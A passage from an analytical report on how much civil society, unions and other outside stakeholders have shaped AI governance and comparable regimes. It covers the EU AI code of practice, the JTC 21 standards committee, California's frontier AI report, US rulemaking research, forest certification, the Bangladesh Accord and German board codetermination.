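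The four named risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the outcome a compromise and finds almost no reference to fundamental rights in the four risks, except a limited one under harmful manipulation.

Companies had asked for the change in the third draft. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained lobbying papers in which Google and Microsoft both argued, in identical wording, for making discrimination an optional risk. The shared wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated or copied from the same source, but weaker evidence that they caused the change, because the drafters gave their own reason for it. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters thought that businesses building products on a general-purpose model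 should answer for violations of rights, because the model has many uses that its developer cannot foresee. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that feedback had led to "substantial changes", which does not show whose feedback changed what.

The partial return in the final text has too many possible causes to attribute it to any one of them. Civil society organisations had protested in an open letter. *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) reports that Reporters Without Borders had walked out, denouncing what it called the exorbitant weight of industry. But Fortune (2025) reported that members of the European Parliament who had helped write the AI Act were also worried that the code was becoming too weak. One of them, Brando Benifei, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the lawmakers had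 secured important provisions on fundamental rights. WITNESS, a human rights group, saw some of the updates as an answer to civil society's calls. Both could be right, since the groups may have alerted the lawmakers, who had the standing to insist on changes.

The Commission also faced pressure in the other direction. The US government's mission to the EU sent it a letter opposing the code, according to Euronews (2025). Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission gave a few leading US companies privileged access near the end. Gardhouse and colleagues repeat this concern, but Oueslati co-wrote both pieces and the later one cites the earlier, so they count as one source.

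The companies also had more leverage than any charity because they could refuse to sign. The code is voluntary, so it would have been nearly worthless without the main developers. Twenty-four companies had signed by the time Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta still refused. Reporters Without Borders left, but this did not stop the code from working. A civil society representative who stayed told Corporate Europe Observatory that staying let officials claim the group's approval, but leaving might lower the minimum standards further.

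Nobody has yet shown that the rights provisions changed what the signatories do. Companies choose the measures they consider "appropriate" and explain their choice, so two companies could treat the same discrimination risk quite differently and both claim to follow the code.

### JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards

The AI Act relies on technical standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing these standards. If the Commission approves a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law.

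The committee does not publish its members' affiliations. For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), researchers searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people involved in it:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

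The European Commission gave a different picture in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission has no official statistics, but it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

These figures differ less than they appear to. Companies and consultancies account for 78 of the 143 people, which leaves 65 (45%) from outside industry. If seven of the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent on the questionnaire, the non-industry share would have been 72 of 143, just over half. Neither count is reliable. The online search could find only people who mention the committee in public, and the Commission says that more than 200 experts take part.

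Both counts also leave out voting rights, which matter most. Four organisations have a legal right to take part and receive EU funding to do so. They represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and, through the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), workers. None of them has a vote. National standards bodies hold the votes, and their AI committees consist mostly of industry members. On the British committee, two of 89 members came from civil society.

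A large company can join several national committees at once. One expert recalled that people from seven countries raised their hands to make very similar points, and they all turned out to have the same line manager. Another said that about 20 people in a typical national committee follow the work and at most five write the standards.

EU funding at least helps the outside organisations keep participating. ETUC receives on average €366,000 a year for all its work on standards, not just AI, and the consumer body ANEC receives €1.37 million. ETUC leads a group on making the committee more inclusive. The small-business organisation chairs the working group on risk management, so a body without a vote can still hold an influential post. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference in the working groups, but the Observatory gives no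 example of wording they changed.

The clearest dispute over the text was about the meaning of "risk". Large US companies wanted the committee to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. That standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, so a company could weigh harm to people's rights against lost profit. The AI Act is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission ruled that the standard was unsuitable for the Act's requirement on quality management.

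An expert who worked on both the international and the European standards said that nobody had challenged the definition internationally until it came up in the context of a law. This suggests that much of the critics' influence came from the law. Critics inside the committee could argue that the definition conflicted with the Act, and the Commission could refuse to approve a standard that used it. In a purely voluntary body, the same objection would have carried no more weight than any other member's opinion.

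Outsiders still cannot check who argued for what. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission about the lack of public access to the committee's agendas, minutes and membership (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration, noted that the Commission was working to improve civil society's participation, and suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The effects on practice will take longer to appear because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

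### California's report on frontier AI

The California case shows more clearly what happened to people's comments. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders to advise the state on the most advanced AI models. Their group published a draft in March 2025 and invited public feedback. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the final version, has a chapter on the feedback and the changes made.

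The group received more than 60 submissions. Academia, business and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them, an unusually even balance for a public consultation.

Some changes match the comments fairly closely. Commenters pointed out that the draft did not define which harmful events companies should report. The final version puts more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition, so that trivial reports do not bury serious ones. Many commenters criticised rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Some thought such thresholds necessary despite their flaws, while others wanted the group to reject them more firmly. The group strengthened its criticism of relying on computing power alone. It also added a discussion of whistleblower protection for people who are not employees.

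Even so, readers cannot tell which sector prompted which change. Bommasani and colleagues did not attribute comments to individuals, because the feedback form had promised privacy. They say they revised the draft in response to "further review, feedback, and the rapid pace of change", without separating the three. Before publishing the draft, the group sought comments from outside experts. Of the 24 reviewers it names, most worked at universities and none is listed under a company or union.

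The report's scope was harder to change than its text. The report excludes AI's effects on jobs because the group understood the governor's request to be about governing the most advanced models. When commenters asked for more on the future of work, the group listed it as a topic for further inquiry but did not widen the scope. NIST also left labour out of its list of generative AI risks, but in California readers can at least see that commenters asked for it and why the group declined.

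Later in 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, drew on the report. The report's March draft already included incident reporting, so the idea cannot have come from the public comments.

### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

Six technology companies (Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft) founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to discuss good practice with non-profits and academics. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the partnership in October 2020.

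In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that it had learned from other members, but that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking. It had seen no sign that membership changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society regularly. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and companies selling the technology were unlikely to support one.

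This complaint is about practice more than published text. The Partnership had published substantial work by then, including a 2019 report that set out ten requirements for the software US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and documented serious shortcomings in those tools. A defender of the Partnership could fairly say that such work informs people outside it, and that a forum for discussion was never meant to bind its members. But Access Now had limited staff, and without binding rules the Partnership had to persuade its members. After about two years, Access Now judged that it was not persuading them.

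One member's judgment is weak evidence, because a group that leaves has a reason to call the body ineffective and groups that stay have a reason to say the opposite. Access Now's departure does show that a membership list can overstate support. Anyone using the Partnership's non-profit membership to measure breadth of participation in September 2020 would have included Access Now.

### Comments and negotiations at US agencies

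Political scientists have better data on US regulation, because agencies must publish a proposed rule, take comments and then publish the final rule. Jason Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. They recorded whether each commenter wanted more regulation or less, and whether the final rule had moved in that direction.

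Rules tended to move in the direction business commenters wanted, and other commenters had no comparable influence. Business had more influence when it sent a larger share of the comments, which seems to support inviting other groups to balance it.

But the study covers mostly routine rules that attracted little public attention, so it may not apply to a subject as prominent as AI. It also measures changes on a single scale from less regulation to more, which misses many useful ones, such as a clearer definition. If business commenters are good at predicting what an agency will accept, they may ask for changes that the agency would have made anyway.

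Later research suggests that the content of comments matters more than their number. *Lost in the Flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) examined more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns on Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules and found that the agency was less responsive to them than to detailed technical comments. A civil society group with one expert may therefore have more influence than one with a million signatures.

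Groups may also influence a rule before the public comment period. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, found that, for about 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, industry had far more contact with the agency before it published a proposal than public interest groups did. A consortium seat could help correct this imbalance by giving outsiders access before there is a draft, though they may not have the staff to use it.

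In negotiated rulemaking, an agency brings companies, advocacy groups and other affected parties together to agree on a proposed rule before it publishes one. Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, agreement normally has to be unanimous, so each interest represented has close to a veto over the group's proposal, though the agency still makes the final decision. Supporters expected negotiation to save time and prevent lawsuits.

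*Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) found that negotiated rulemaking at the EPA neither saved time nor reduced litigation. The agency's negotiated rules took nearly three years on average, about as long as its other rules. Six of the 12 faced court challenges, a higher rate than for the agency's significant rules in general. Negotiation can create new disputes over who gets a seat and what the parties agreed to.

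Twelve rules is a small sample, and the agency chose which ones to negotiate. If it picked the most contentious, those rules might have fared even worse without negotiation. Philip Harter, an early advocate of the method, replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000) that Coglianese had counted the wrong cases and that negotiation had saved time. Langbein and Kerwin (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation versus Conventional Rule Making*, interviewed participants in eight negotiated and six conventional EPA rules. Those who had negotiated were more satisfied and said they had learned more. None of these studies measured whether the rules reduced pollution, so they don't show whether including advocacy groups made anyone safer.

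### Multi-stakeholder initiatives, forests and factories

Since the 1990s, companies and civil society groups have jointly run many voluntary schemes to prevent abuses in industries such as clothing, mining and palm oil. Like an AI consortium, these multi-stakeholder initiatives include both companies and their critics, though most also set standards for their members.

MSI Integrity, a non-profit that spent about a decade studying such schemes, reviewed 40 of them in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020). It concluded that the schemes had not been effective at holding companies accountable for abuses, protecting people's rights or providing remedies to victims, though they could be useful for dialogue and building trust. Civil society groups often had seats on the governing bodies, but the people the schemes were meant to protect, such as farm workers or villagers near a mine, had seats in only 13%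 of the schemes and never held a majority.

The review mostly examined how the schemes were designed, for example whether they had a complaints procedure that victims could use. It therefore provides stronger evidence about missing safeguards than about what happened to workers. MSI Integrity found little evidence that the schemes protected people, but few schemes had commissioned studies that could have provided such evidence. The review also had no comparison group of similar industries without a scheme.

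Forest certification allows a more direct comparison. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) divides its members into economic, social and environmental chambers, each with a third of the votes, so companies cannot pass a standard alone. The US forest industry's trade association created a rival, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). *Comparing Sustainable Forest Management Certifications Standards* (Clark and Kozar, 2011) reviewed 35 publications that compared at least two of the FSC, the SFI and a Canadian scheme. The FSC performed best on ecological health and soil protection, while its rivals did better on sustained timber production.

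That pattern would appear if votes shape the text, but also if environmentalists had founded the scheme with the rules they wanted, which is largely what happened. The comparison is also imperfect because the SFI later brought environmental and social groups onto its own board. Most of the 35 publications were not academic papers, and some came from industry or campaign groups that favoured particular schemes.

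Stricter written standards have not reliably reduced harm. *Does Eco-Certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018) compared certified forests in Mexico with similar uncertified ones and found no evidence that FSC certification reduced deforestation. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) found that certification reduced deforestation there by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008. The effect may depend on which forests seek certification, because certification would change little if well-run forests applied first.

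The clothing industry offers a case where practice clearly changed. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, clothing brands and two global union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety. Unions had half the seats on its steering committee. The brands had to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration and did so twice, and in 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs.

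Unions were probably not the only reason. A group of mainly North American companies set up a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, with no union as a party. By the end of 2018, both schemes reported that their factories had finished about nine-tenths of the required repairs. The disaster had put every brand under pressure, and both schemes could cut off factories that did not comply. The unions' distinctive contribution was a way to force a reluctant brand to pay, which would matter most after public attention faded.

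### Worker seats on German boards

The strongest research design in this field concerns worker seats on company boards. German law used to require every stock corporation to give workers a third of the seats on its supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. In August 1994 the government abolished this requirement for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for older ones.

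A company founded in July 1994 therefore had worker representatives, while a similar company founded that September did not. Companies founded just before and after the reform should otherwise be much alike, so comparing them largely avoids the problem that some founders wanted worker representatives anyway. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) made this comparison in *Labor in the Boardroom*. They also looked at firms of another legal type, which the reform did not affect, to check whether companies founded later differed for some other reason.

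Seats for worker representatives had no effect on wages and did not increase workers' share of the firm's income. The researchers found no sign of the fall in investment that critics had long predicted. If anything, companies with worker seats invested more.

Workers held only a third of the votes, so shareholders could always outvote them. In *What Does Codetermination Do?*, Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022) reviewed this and other research on worker representation and found effects that were zero or small and positive. They suggest this is partly because the representatives have limited authority. German workers also have works councils and unions that bargain over pay, so a board seat may add little.

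Wages are a poor proxy for what a union would want from an AI consortium. A representative might warn the board about a dangerous machine without changing anyone's pay, and this study would not detect that. Still, the study greatly weakens the common argument that giving workers a minority of seats is enough to change outcomes.

### Votes, money, reasons and enforcement

The cases differ in how much power outsiders had and in what happened if someone ignored the result:

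| Case | Outsiders' formal power | Means of enforcement | Clearest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Comments | The AI Act, though signing is voluntary | Text, in part |
| JTC 21 | Comments and some leading posts, but no vote for the funded groups | The Commission can refuse to approve a standard | Text, though the members' role is unclear |
| California report | Comments | None | Text |
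| Forest Stewardship Council | Two-thirds of the votes | Loss of the certificate | Text; mixed evidence on harm |
| Bangladesh Accord | Half the seats | Binding arbitration and loss of orders | Practice |
| German boards | A third of the votes | Company law | No effect on wages |

Enforcement is the factor most likely to have affected results. Practice changed most clearly in Bangladesh, where a factory could lose its customers and a brand could lose an arbitration case. It also changed under the companies' own scheme, where factories faced the same threat but unions had no seats. In the coal mines, the union's safety committees could likewise call on inspectors with legal powers. Even the dispute over "risk" at JTC 21 depended on a law that the Commission had to apply.

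Votes seem to help when outsiders have enough of them to block a decision. The FSC's environmental and social members can do that, and so could the unions in the Accord. German worker representatives could not, and ETUC cannot. But founders who give outsiders a veto usually already accept strict rules, which probably explains part of the apparent effect of votes. Negotiated rulemaking is another reason for caution, because it gave everyone a near-veto but did not clearly speed up decisions or reduce conflict.

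There is less evidence on funding. EU grants pay for people to attend meetings and read drafts, and without this money ETUC might have no one on the committee. However, no study here compares funded with unfunded groups, and the large companies still have more staff. Small organisations seem to need funding to take part, but it seems to do little to make others listen to them.

Published reasons mainly help outsiders see what influenced a decision. California's account of its changes does not prove that civil society influenced the text, but it narrows the possibilities far more than the EU chairs' general thanks for feedback. Having to explain its decisions could plausibly also discourage an agency from ignoring a good argument, but none of these cases tests that effect.

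This evidence comes from a handful of cases, chosen partly because someone had already studied them. Researchers are less likely to study bodies whose outside members drew little attention, whether or not those members achieved anything. The most rigorous study measured wages. The studies closest to AI are the least rigorous, and none of the AI cases has yet produced a measurement of harm.
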